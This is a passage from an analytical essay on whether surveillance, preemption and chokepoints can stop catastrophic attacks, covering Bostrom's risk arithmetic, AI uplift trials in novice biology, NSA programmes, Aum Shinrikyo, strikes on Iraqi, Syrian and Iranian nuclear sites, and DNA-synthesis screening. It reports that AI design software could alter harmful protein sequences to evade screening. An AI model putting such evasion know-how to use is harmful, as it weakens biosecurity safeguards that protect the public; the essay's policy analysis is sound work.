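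Sotos writes that nobody knows whether anything "short of pervasive and perfect surveillance" could reduce P to zero, but P doesn't have to be zero. By his formula, a median survival time of 1,000 years requires E × P to be no more than about 0.0007, and governments could meet that limit by lowering either E or P.

### Why halving the attackers might achieve so little

Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, but this seems to contradict the formula for yearly risk. If that risk is 9.5 per cent, halving q cuts it nearly in half, to 4.9 per cent.

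The two results differ because Bostrom is uncertain how many attackers, K, it would take to destroy civilization with a future technology. K might be one for a pathogen, or several hundred for bombs that each destroy a city. He treats every order of magnitude as about equally likely (a log-uniform prior). If the residual has R members, civilization falls if K is at most R, so halving R helps only if K lies between R/2 and R.

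That interval spans log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, orders of magnitude. If the values of K that would bring civilization down extend over three orders of magnitude, halving the residual removes 0.3/3, or 10 per cent, of the risk. If they extend over six, it removes 5 per cent. For a residual of one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, the range from one attacker to 8,000 covers 3.9 orders of magnitude, so halving the residual removes about 8 per cent.

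These results hold whatever reduces the number of successful attackers. Halving the residual, intercepting half the attempts, and hardening that made half the attempts fail would each have the same effect. The table compares Bostrom's assumption with the earlier example, in which one success is enough and the starting risk is 9.5 per cent a year.

| Cut in the number of successful attacks | Risk removed, K uncertain over three orders of magnitude | Risk removed, K uncertain over six | Risk removed in the earlier example |
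|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Tenfold | 33 per cent | 17 per cent | 90 per cent |
| A hundredfold | 67 per cent | 33 per cent | 99 per cent |
| A thousandfold | 100 per cent | 50 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

Bostrom uses his figure to show that changing people's motives would achieve little, but it counts equally against partial surveillance. On his assumption, a police force that stopped nine in ten attempts would remove only 17 to 33 per cent of the risk. This helps to explain why he calls for extremely effective policing. It also means that a moderate increase in surveillance, the kind a democracy might accept, would reduce the risk much less than its supporters might expect.

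Partial hardening has the same weakness, unless masks and clean air are good enough to make an epidemic shrink. In that case, moderately good protection can prevent nearly all the deaths rather than a fixed share of them.

Partial measures can also greatly reduce the risk when combined, because their effects add up on a logarithmic scale. Halving the residual, intercepting 90 per cent of attempts and hardening targets a hundredfold would cut successful attacks by a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 orders of magnitude, if the measures were independent. That would remove all the risk in the three-order case and 55 per cent of it in the six-order case.

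### Eight million false alarms

Very reliable detection would also bring many innocent people under suspicion. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people were plotters, a monitoring system that flagged 99 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everybody else would find 7,920 plotters, miss 80, and flag about 8 million innocent people. Someone it flagged would have about one chance in a thousand of being a plotter.

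The system would flag about a thousand innocent people for each plotter it caught, ten times as many as Bostrom thought a frightened public would agree to jail. To meet his ratio, it could wrongly flag no more than one person in 10,000, and the police would still jail about 800,000 innocent people. He also mentions a policy of locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. The people flagged in this example would, on average, have a chance well below 1 per cent.

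A second, independent test of the same quality would clear all but about 8,000 of the innocent people. It would also clear some plotters, raising the number missed from 80 to about 160. The tests might not be independent, though, because both could flag a chemistry teacher with an unusual hobby.

How often the system screens people also matters. If it screens everyone once a year and produces 8 million false alarms, and each takes an officer ten hours to check, about 44,000 full-time officers could do the work, which is feasible for the whole world. If it screened everyone daily at the same error rate, 10 million officers would have to be on duty each day, and an ordinary person would have about a 30 per cent chance of being flagged at least once a year.

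False alarms are much easier to justify if they lead to a short conversation or a delayed purchase instead of prison. But the software would still miss the 80 plotters. If one in ten of them succeeded, there would be eight attacks, and even one would be too many if the pathogen could kill billions. Setting the software to flag people on weaker evidence would catch more plotters but also cause more false alarms.

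Watching fewer people reduces the number of false alarms but not the proportion of people wrongly flagged. If a million people were able to attack and one of them was plotting to, the same system would wrongly flag about 1,000. That is still many innocent people for one plotter, but it would mean a modest number of interviews instead of millions.

### How many people could attack

Sotos tried to estimate the number of potential attackers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015 carried about 1.56 million different author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He warns that far fewer people were engineering organisms, because an author may have contributed only statistics. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and some way to deliver the weapon. He estimates that only about two people, the leaders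 of the United States and Russia, could end civilization with nuclear weapons, even though descriptions of the weapons have circulated for decades.

AI could raise the number by giving untrained people expert help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks resembling parts of the work of making a virus.

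Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three main tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), but the AI group tended to get further through the individual steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

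AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so people with more practice using them might get better results.

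A common explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires manual skill that nobody can learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another reason in the transcripts of the 2025 trial, which show that the models often gave bad advice, including on steps that needed only a computer. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the most serious mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial is therefore evidence about mid-2025 models, and a repeat with current ones could well find a larger effect.

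*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals not to rely on people's lack of laboratory experience for protection. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Such people far outnumber experts. But the 2025 trial supplied the laboratory and the materials, so its success rates don't measure how many people could carry out a whole project by themselves.

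### How many would try

There is much less evidence about q. Bostrom guesses that it is more than one person in a million, but offers no survey or count to support this. He argues that a large enough population will include somebody willing to do almost any given act, and points to hackers who attack city services for money, ideology or curiosity. He accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would do this. One in a million is also a share of the population, whereas q is a yearly rate. If each member of the residual waited 20 years before acting, q would be one in 20 million.

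His real examples are the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Two such groups in about 30 years, among some 6.5 billion people, is roughly one for every 100 billion person-years, which is 100,000 times lower than the one in a million used in the earlier example. At that rate, if a million people were able to attack and one attempt in ten succeeded, the risk would be about one in a million a year.

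The true rate is almost certainly higher. Some plotters never came to light, and others may have given up, or never started, because the weapons were too hard to make. Easier weapons would tempt some of those people. Ability and intent may also be linked. Sotos points out that someone who learns a technique in order to end civilization is almost certain to use it. But people with long scientific careers have more to lose than most, and their colleagues might notice if they became dangerous.

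Forecasts provide a rough check on the overall risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely humans were to cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. A large outbreak meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent. After the forecasters saw the results of the 2025 trial, the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

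An outbreak that kills 15 per cent of humanity would kill more than 10,000 times as many people as one that kills 100,000, so the forecasters must think the present risk of devastation is below their 0.2 per cent. Even if every outbreak in that 0.2 per cent were a deliberate attack able to devastate civilization, intercepting 95 per cent of attacks would reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000 without any further hardening.

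That could change as AI improves. The forecasters put the risk at 0.7 per cent if a new trial were to find that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They expected the risk to rise much less than fivefold, perhaps because accidents and trained scientists already account for much of it, or because would-be attackers face obstacles besides a lack of laboratory skill.

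## How well surveillance and preemption have worked

Nobody can directly measure what share of attempts the authorities intercept, because plotters who give up unnoticed leave no trace and agencies keep many of their successes secret. But inquiries, inspectors and researchers have reconstructed enough cases to give some idea of whether prevention could reach the 99.9 per cent success rate that the worst Type-1 threats might require. These cases include small groups of plotters, secret government weapons programmes and attempts to destroy those programmes by force.

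### Telephone records

A US National Security Agency (NSA) programme was the closest a democracy has publicly come to watching everybody for signs of terrorism. For years the agency collected American telephone records in bulk, which showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. An analyst started from a "seed" number with a suspected link to terrorism and could look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 75 new contacts, one search would take in more than 420,000 numbers. In 2012 analysts used about 300 seeds.

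After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed it. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), by the board's then chairman, describes it as an independent agency that makes sure counterterrorism respects privacy and civil liberties. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Free Government Information, a site that tracks official documents, also quotes the board's finding that the programme never directly helped to uncover an unknown plot. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The board recommended ending the programme, with two of its five members dissenting.

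Secrecy made the telephone records programme look more effective than it was. The NSA's director had told Congress that the agency's surveillance had helped against 54 terrorist plots or other "events", but only about a dozen of these involved the telephone records. Defenders of secret surveillance often say that its successes have to stay secret too, but that defence is weak here because the board saw classified briefings and documents.

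A better defence of the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records is that it was a kind of insurance. Seven years without a success do not prove that it was useless against something that might happen once in 50 years. The records could also reassure investigators that a foreign plotter had no accomplices in America. However, the results of the system that replaced it do little to support this defence. In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower system in which telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested some of them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that this system cost about $100 million over four years and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have.

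PCLOB judged another NSA programme much more favourably. This programme collected the calls and emails of chosen foreigners abroad, and had about 89,000 targets in 2013. In roughly 30 of the cases the board reviewed, it supplied the first clue to an unknown plot or terrorist. Unlike the telephone records, it captured what people said. The failure of the telephone programme is therefore evidence against collecting limited information about everybody, but less clearly against Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, which would also record what people say and do.

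### Tips, informants and warnings nobody used

American authorities have discovered most of the plots they stopped through traditional investigative methods. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014) examined the cases of 225 people accused of jihadist terrorism in the United States after September 2001. Informants, tips from families and communities, and other targeted methods started most of the investigations, while the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records started at most 1.8 per cent.

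*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2010) covers 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. Sixty-eight failed before the attack, and more than 80 per cent of those came to light because a police officer or a member of the public noticed something.

These figures make targeted methods look somewhat more effective than they are. In some of the informant cases, the FBI supplied the fake bomb and much of the plan, and nobody knows whether the suspect would have attacked anyone without that help. Informants are also most useful against people who recruit, boast or ask for advice. A Type-1 technology would be dangerous because one person could use it without doing any of those things.

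A warning also has to reach somebody who will act on it. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker told the American embassy that he feared his son had fallen in with extremists in Yemen. On Christmas Day the son boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. It burned instead of exploding, and the other passengers overpowered him. American agencies had enough information to stop him before he boarded, but no one had put it together.

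### Aum Shinrikyo

The police had many chances to stop the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. In 1989 its members murdered a lawyer who was campaigning against it, along with his wife and baby son, and one of the killers dropped a sect badge in the family's flat. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from the sect's building in Tokyo, where members were trying to spread disease. Local officials asked to go inside, but the sect refused, so the officials inspected only the exterior.

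In June 1994 the Aum Shinrikyo sect released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, and eight people died. The police focused on a local man who had raised the alarm and whose wife was among the victims. By the end of the year, they had found chemical traces of nerve gas in soil near the sect's compound, and they planned a raid for 22 March 1995. The sect learned that a raid was coming and attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

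A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, later reconstructed the sect's weapons work in a study published by the think tank CNAS (2011). The team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect. It found that the police had pursued Aum half-heartedly, that they were wary of interfering with a religious body, and that regional forces shared little information. Making nerve gas was not a crime in Japan until after the subway attack.

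NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that the sect's failed biological programme has received far less attention than its chemical attacks. The biological programme may be the more important case for judging prevention. The sect made several attempts to cause mass illness, and as far as anyone knows they hurt nobody. Tokyo was safe because the attackers were incompetent. The police intercepted none of the attempts and learned of them only after arresting members in 1995.

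Even weak police pressure did some good. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported what the police had found in the soil, and the sect hurriedly destroyed most of its nerve gas. The subway attackers had to use a rushed and impure batch, which probably saved many lives.

The Aum case is therefore a poor argument for watching everybody, because the police already knew the name and address of the group they needed to watch. They were unwilling to search it, and no law banned what they would have found. The case better supports the narrow measures Bostrom also proposes, such as tracking dangerous materials and protecting whistleblowers.

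### Chatbot companies and the police

AI companies have recently become a source of tips. People tell chatbots things they might not tell a friend, and some companies scan conversations for signs of planned violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. It is also working on ways to intervene earlier when a user seems fixated on violence.

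OpenAI gave no breakdown of the referrals and, as Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, no baseline for comparison. Nobody can work out a detection rate or a false-alarm rate without knowing how many users the company considered, how many of those it referred were planning an attack, and how many dangerous users it missed. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027 and will be most useful if they include what the police found.

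The best-known failure concerns the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died in February 2026. The province and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. Their central allegation is that the company flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). OpenAI has said it banned the account but saw no credible or imminent plan, its standard for referring a case to police. No court has yet decided whether an AI company has a duty to warn. The province's attorney general also says OpenAI refused to share the attacker's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

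If the allegation is true, the software worked and the problem was the decision afterwards, much as it was with Aum. But that decision looks easier in hindsight, because many people type violent fantasies into a chatbot and never hurt anyone. A company that reported all of them would refer many innocent users to the police. Lawsuits like this one will probably lead companies to refer more people, but a careful plotter could run an openly available model on a private computer, where no company is watching.

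### Missed programmes and imaginary ones

The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for well over a decade, even though governments are much larger than sects and their programmes ought to be easier to find. It helped to draw up the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that banned these weapons, and then greatly expanded its own programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The treaty had no system of inspections. In 1979 a leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible.

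Western governments grasped the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Satellites and intercepted messages had given some grounds for suspicion, but a laboratory making weapons can look like one making vaccines.

While American intelligence was failing to see the full extent of a huge Soviet biological programme, it probably also reported attacks that had never happened. In 1981 the American government announced that a "yellow rain" falling on villages in Southeast Asia was a toxic weapon supplied by Moscow. Scientists who examined the yellow spots found pollen and concluded that they were bee droppings.

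American intelligence made both kinds of mistake about Iraq too. During the 1980s, international inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared and found nothing seriously wrong, but the problem was the sites it had not declared. The United States and its allies had limited success against Iraq's nuclear plants in the 1991 Gulf War because they did not know which ones existed or where they were, as Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) explain in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. American planners began that war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and United Nations inspectors later found more than 20.

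In 2002, American intelligence agencies made the opposite error. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) says the United States attacked in 2003 partly because of a nuclear programme that did not exist. Searchers found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons either. One important source, an Iraqi exile code-named Curveball, had invented his account of mobile biological laboratories. The invasion and its aftermath killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

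Underestimating Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991 helped to cause the later overestimate. Analysts were determined not to repeat the mistake, and they tended to read missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. Saddam Hussein made this worse, because he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. An agency that lowers its standard of proof after missing a programme will miss fewer in future, but it will also report more that don't exist.

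In 2003, inspectors in Iraq judged its nuclear programme more accurately than analysts abroad. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, told the Security Council on 7 March that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. He was right, but the invasion began 13 days later. Accurate surveillance does not prevent an attack based on a false alarm if the governments planning the attack disregard the findings.

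Surveillance has had some successes. Western agencies had been following a secret Iranian enrichment plant near Qom for some time before Iran disclosed it in 2009. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under full international inspection, although Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to. But nuclear programmes need large buildings and rare materials, and a biological programme needs much less of either. The Soviet case suggests that a biological programme can stay hidden for a long time in a closed society.

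### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs. Many people still see the strike as the model of successful preventive action. The reactor never operated, and Iraq never built a bomb.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to conclude that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor, and that the attack led it to start one. A later article from USC Dornsife quotes her describing Iraq's earlier efforts as "directionless and disorganized". In her policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), she writes that Iraq intended Osirak to teach its scientists the skills they would need for a second reactor, which would be better suited to making plutonium and free of inspections. France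 had promised to shut Osirak down if it detected any attempt to use the reactor for weapons.

After Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor, Saddam committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, according to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a nuclear weapon. Inspectors dismantled the programme only after Saddam's invasion of Kuwait had led to war.

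Braut-Hegghammer acknowledges that the strike forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and that the new programme was very inefficient. No one can know what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Saddam might have decided to build a bomb anyway a few years later, with a trained workforce and a working reactor. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) still counts Osirak as a success in setting back a programme at an early stage. Both views can be right, since a strike can delay a bomb while making the government more determined to get one.

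### Syria and the conditions for success

Syria is the strongest case for preemption by force. On the night of 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, where Syria was secretly constructing a reactor with North Korean help. Syria cleared the site and denied that it had been building a reactor. 19FortyFive reports that the IAEA confirmed traces of a reactor but could not fully verify the finding because of Syrian concealment. It also reports that nobody found any plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

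Syria did not rebuild the reactor. Four years after the raid, the country fell into civil war, and the Islamic State came to control the area around the site. If the reactor had been running by then, the group might have captured it. Israel did not officially admit to the raid until 2018, and its silence probably made it easier for the Syrian government not to retaliate.

Fuhrmann and Kreps compared 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether cases like these were typical. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because bombers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The most successful attackers struck long before the target was close to having a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

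This is thin evidence for a general rule. Only two of the attacks took place in peacetime, both by Israel, so the finding about delay comes down to Osirak and Syria. The researchers also had to guess how fast each programme would have advanced if nobody had attacked it. Their explanation of why those two strikes worked is more useful than an average. Writing in 2012, they doubted that an attack on Iran would share the same advantages:

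| Condition that helped the attackers | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, as they saw it in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The important facilities were in one place | Yes | Yes | No, Iran had spread them out |
| Attackers knew where the facilities were | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not all of them |
| The country needed foreign help to rebuild | Yes, and France refused it | Yes | Much less |

Braut-Hegghammer reaches a similar view in her brief, but for different reasons. She suggests that an attack on a country with only a few facilities may persuade it that a bomb is too expensive. A country that has already mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and an attack may convince its leaders that they need a deterrent. She placed Iran in this group. If a country is partway to making its own material, an attack could have either effect.

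### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, according to a think tank's assessment reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The think tank saw no route to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, describes damage at several other stages of the programme, including a centrifuge factory. The Pentagon estimated in July 2025 that the strikes had delayed the programme by up to two years.

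A country that wants a bomb can use the uranium it has already enriched. By the IAEA's account, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent needed for weapons. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 they had been unable to do so for 17 months.

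Inspectors have never seen Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is inside a tunnel network that the attackers bombed.

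On 27 February 2026, after the first campaign, the IAEA reported regular activity at the bombed enrichment sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). Satellites showed that people were working there but not what they were doing. The next day the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That phase of the war lasted until April. Most of the reported targets were military, but the attackers also hit several nuclear sites.

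The new attacks left inspectors even less able to see what Iran was doing. The IAEA stopped its verification work in the country after 28 February, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). In its earlier *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, the institute named Pickaxe Mountain, a deep tunnel complex, as a place where Iran might rebuild.

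By November, inspectors had returned only to Bushehr, an undamaged power station that runs on Russian fuel. Iran said it could not discuss further monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and complained that the IAEA had lost track of the uranium. Unlike the three European countries, the United States had attacked the sites to which it was demanding access, and it was threatening to attack them again.

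The strikes have probably delayed any Iranian bomb. Iran does not appear to have built one, and its capacity to enrich uranium is far smaller than it was. But the strikes have also made it harder to be certain that Iran cannot build a weapon. Before June 2025 inspectors knew how much near-weapons-grade uranium Iran had and could check it, which they can no longer do. CFR's *Better Than Nothing Deals* concludes that an air war alone cannot eliminate a nuclear programme like Iran's.

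The attacks may also affect what other governments decide. A country close to having a bomb might hope that its enemies won't attack for fear of pushing it to build one, but *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) notes that this position can also invite a preventive attack. Governments that watched Iran could decide to stay well away from the threshold, or to hide their work until they had crossed it. If they hide it, any later strike will depend on the kind of intelligence that failed in Iraq. A state that sabotaged a rival's AI project would face a similar problem, because the rival would probably move what was left somewhere harder to see.

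### How far short of 99.9 per cent

The only rough interception rate in these cases comes from the American plots of 1999 to 2009, 79 per cent of which failed before the attack. The remaining 21 per cent is about 200 times what a 99.9 per cent standard would allow. The comparison is a little unfair to the police, who would have far more money and public support if one missed plot could kill millions, and more time if the weapon took longer to prepare than a bomb or a shooting. But many of the failed plotters were amateurs, and the figure leaves out anyone who abandoned an attack unnoticed.

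Nobody could show in advance that a system met the standard. An agency would need to see it stop about 3,000 attempts in a row to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a thousand gets through, but only a few groups are known to have seriously tried to cause mass death with biological weapons. A government that built Bostrom's Panopticon would have to trust it without that evidence, perhaps for decades.

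Some successes stay secret, which makes the public record look worse than the real one. Israel's strike on Syria's reactor might have stayed secret if American officials had not shown their evidence to Congress and the press in 2008. Even the agencies don't see the successes of deterrence, because someone who never starts a plot for fear of arrest appears in no file. But failures stay secret too. The Soviet programme was a hidden failure for about 16 years, and the police would probably never have heard of Aum's biological attacks if the sect had not gone on to use nerve gas. The true success rate is therefore uncertain, and secrecy alone doesn't justify assuming that it is high.

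AI could help most where the authorities already have the evidence but fail to connect it. Software that could read every police file, embassy cable and odor complaint might have linked the warnings about Aum, or about the man on the Detroit flight. Suppose the police stop 80 plots in 100 and already hold a usable clue to 15 of the 20 they miss. If software picked up nine in ten of those clues, and officials always acted on them, the police would stop 93.5 plots in 100. If the threat were ordinary terrorism, that would save many lives, but the 6.5 plots that still got through would be 65 times as many as the standard allows.

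To close the rest of the gap, governments would have to collect new evidence by watching more people more closely. AI reduces the work this takes, because a human analyst no longer has to choose 300 telephone numbers a year. But software would still raise millions of false alarms if it screened the whole world at the error rates considered earlier. It would also have very few real mass-casualty plots to learn from, and the next plotter may do something different.

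AI will help states hide secret weapons programmes and help others detect them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a technological race between detection and concealment. Analysts can search far more satellite images and trade records than before, but new technologies may also let a weapons programme fit into a smaller space, and AI may reduce the hands-on experience it needs. Better software might have spotted the work at Iran's bombed sites sooner, but finding out what was in the containers underground would still take an inspector, a spy or a defector.

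## Can monitoring be confined to a few materials, machines and facilities?

The inspectors who lost track of Iran's uranium had monitored it by counting and weighing material in a small number of buildings, without having to watch ordinary Iranians. The IAEA does this at about 1,300 facilities and other sites on less than €200 million a year. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would cost that much in under two hours. If other dangerous technologies also depend on a few materials, machines or services, governments could watch those and leave nearly everybody alone.

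### What makes a chokepoint work

A chokepoint is a scarce material, machine or service that an attacker needs and that few suppliers control. Watching it gives good protection only under four conditions:

- It is necessary, so that no version of the attack works without it.
- It is scarce, so that inspectors can keep track of everyone who makes or holds it.
- It is hard to replace, so that an attacker who can't buy it can't make it or use something else.
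- Its use is visible, because it leaves signs that an outsider can check, such as radiation, heat or an invoice.

A good chokepoint reduces the number of people able to attack. If it kept the material from all but 1,000 of the million potential attackers in the earlier example, the yearly risk would fall to about 1 in 10,000 without any arrests. But those 1,000 would include people who handle the material at work, and a determined plotter would try to bribe one of them or get hired.

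Besides checking declared stocks, which is mostly bookkeeping, the authorities have to look for undeclared material. This takes intelligence work, and governments have failed at it most often.

### Fissile material

Nuclear weapons meet the four conditions better than anything else in this debate, because the material they need comes only from large, expensive plants. According to Bostrom, no non-state group is believed to have ever had a nuclear weapon.

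Inspection of a declared plant works roughly as follows:

1. The government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where.
2. The plant keeps a ledger. The opening stock plus deliveries, minus shipments, should equal the closing stock.
3. Inspectors compare the ledger with the records of the plants that sent or received the material, then measure a random sample of the containers.
4. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has moved or opened anything.

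Random sampling saves inspectors a great deal of work, and a thief can't know which containers they will choose. Suppose a plant has 1,000 containers and someone has taken material from ten of them. Inspectors who open 100 at random have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If they open 250, the chance rises to 94 per cent.

Bookkeeping is less reliable at plants that handle material in bulk. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the ledger could be wrong by 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so inspectors there rely heavily on cameras and seals.

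After Iraq's undeclared sites came to light, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997. It gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but a government can still refuse to sign, expel the inspectors or leave the non-proliferation treaty, as North Korea did.

Limits on access to nuclear material have held partly because of physics and partly because the governments that own the material want to keep it from terrorists and from one another. The main exporters of nuclear equipment have also coordinated their controls since the 1970s. These limits have stopped small groups much better than they have stopped states, which can build their own plants.

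### Synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a sequence the customer supplies. A careful company confirms who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order, and it compares the sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist looks at it, because many harmless genes resemble dangerous ones. The company may then ask the customer for an explanation, refuse the order or report it.

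This chokepoint is weaker than the nuclear one because synthetic DNA is cheap, many companies sell it, and laboratories can buy machines to make it themselves. Some pathogens also exist in nature or in existing collections, so not every attack requires synthetic DNA. Bostrom suggests that governments could have a few closely monitored providers make DNA as a service, instead of letting anybody own a machine. That would restore some of the scarcity, but legitimate laboratories would have to wait for deliveries and would depend on a few suppliers.

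The companies in the main industry consortium screen voluntarily and say they account for about 80 per cent of the market. They may stop a smaller share of plotters, because a plotter can choose a company that doesn't screen. Each company also sees only its own orders, so it may not know that a competitor has just turned a customer away. Screening therefore needs to cover nearly all suppliers, which is hard to achieve without a law.

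At the end of 2025, no US federal law required every supplier to screen, and Britain had only voluntary guidance. Under an American framework issued in 2024, researchers with federal funding were supposed to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. His administration's AI plan that July called for enforcement instead of voluntary assurances and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments.

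Even the companies that did screen could miss some harmful proteins. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI design software could alter the sequences of some of these proteins enough to evade screening programs. The team worked only on computers. It had warned suppliers and officials well before publishing, and the makers of the screening software had issued updates that caught most but not all of the altered sequences. The team also restricted access to the most sensitive details.

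So a screening database needs constant testing and repair, much like antivirus software. A gap does little harm if friendly researchers find it first, and this one was repaired quietly without putting any customer under general surveillance. But nobody can be sure that friendly researchers will always find the gaps first.

### Counting and locating AI chips

Training a leading AI model takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. A data centre with 100,000 such chips draws about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, which makes it hard to hide.

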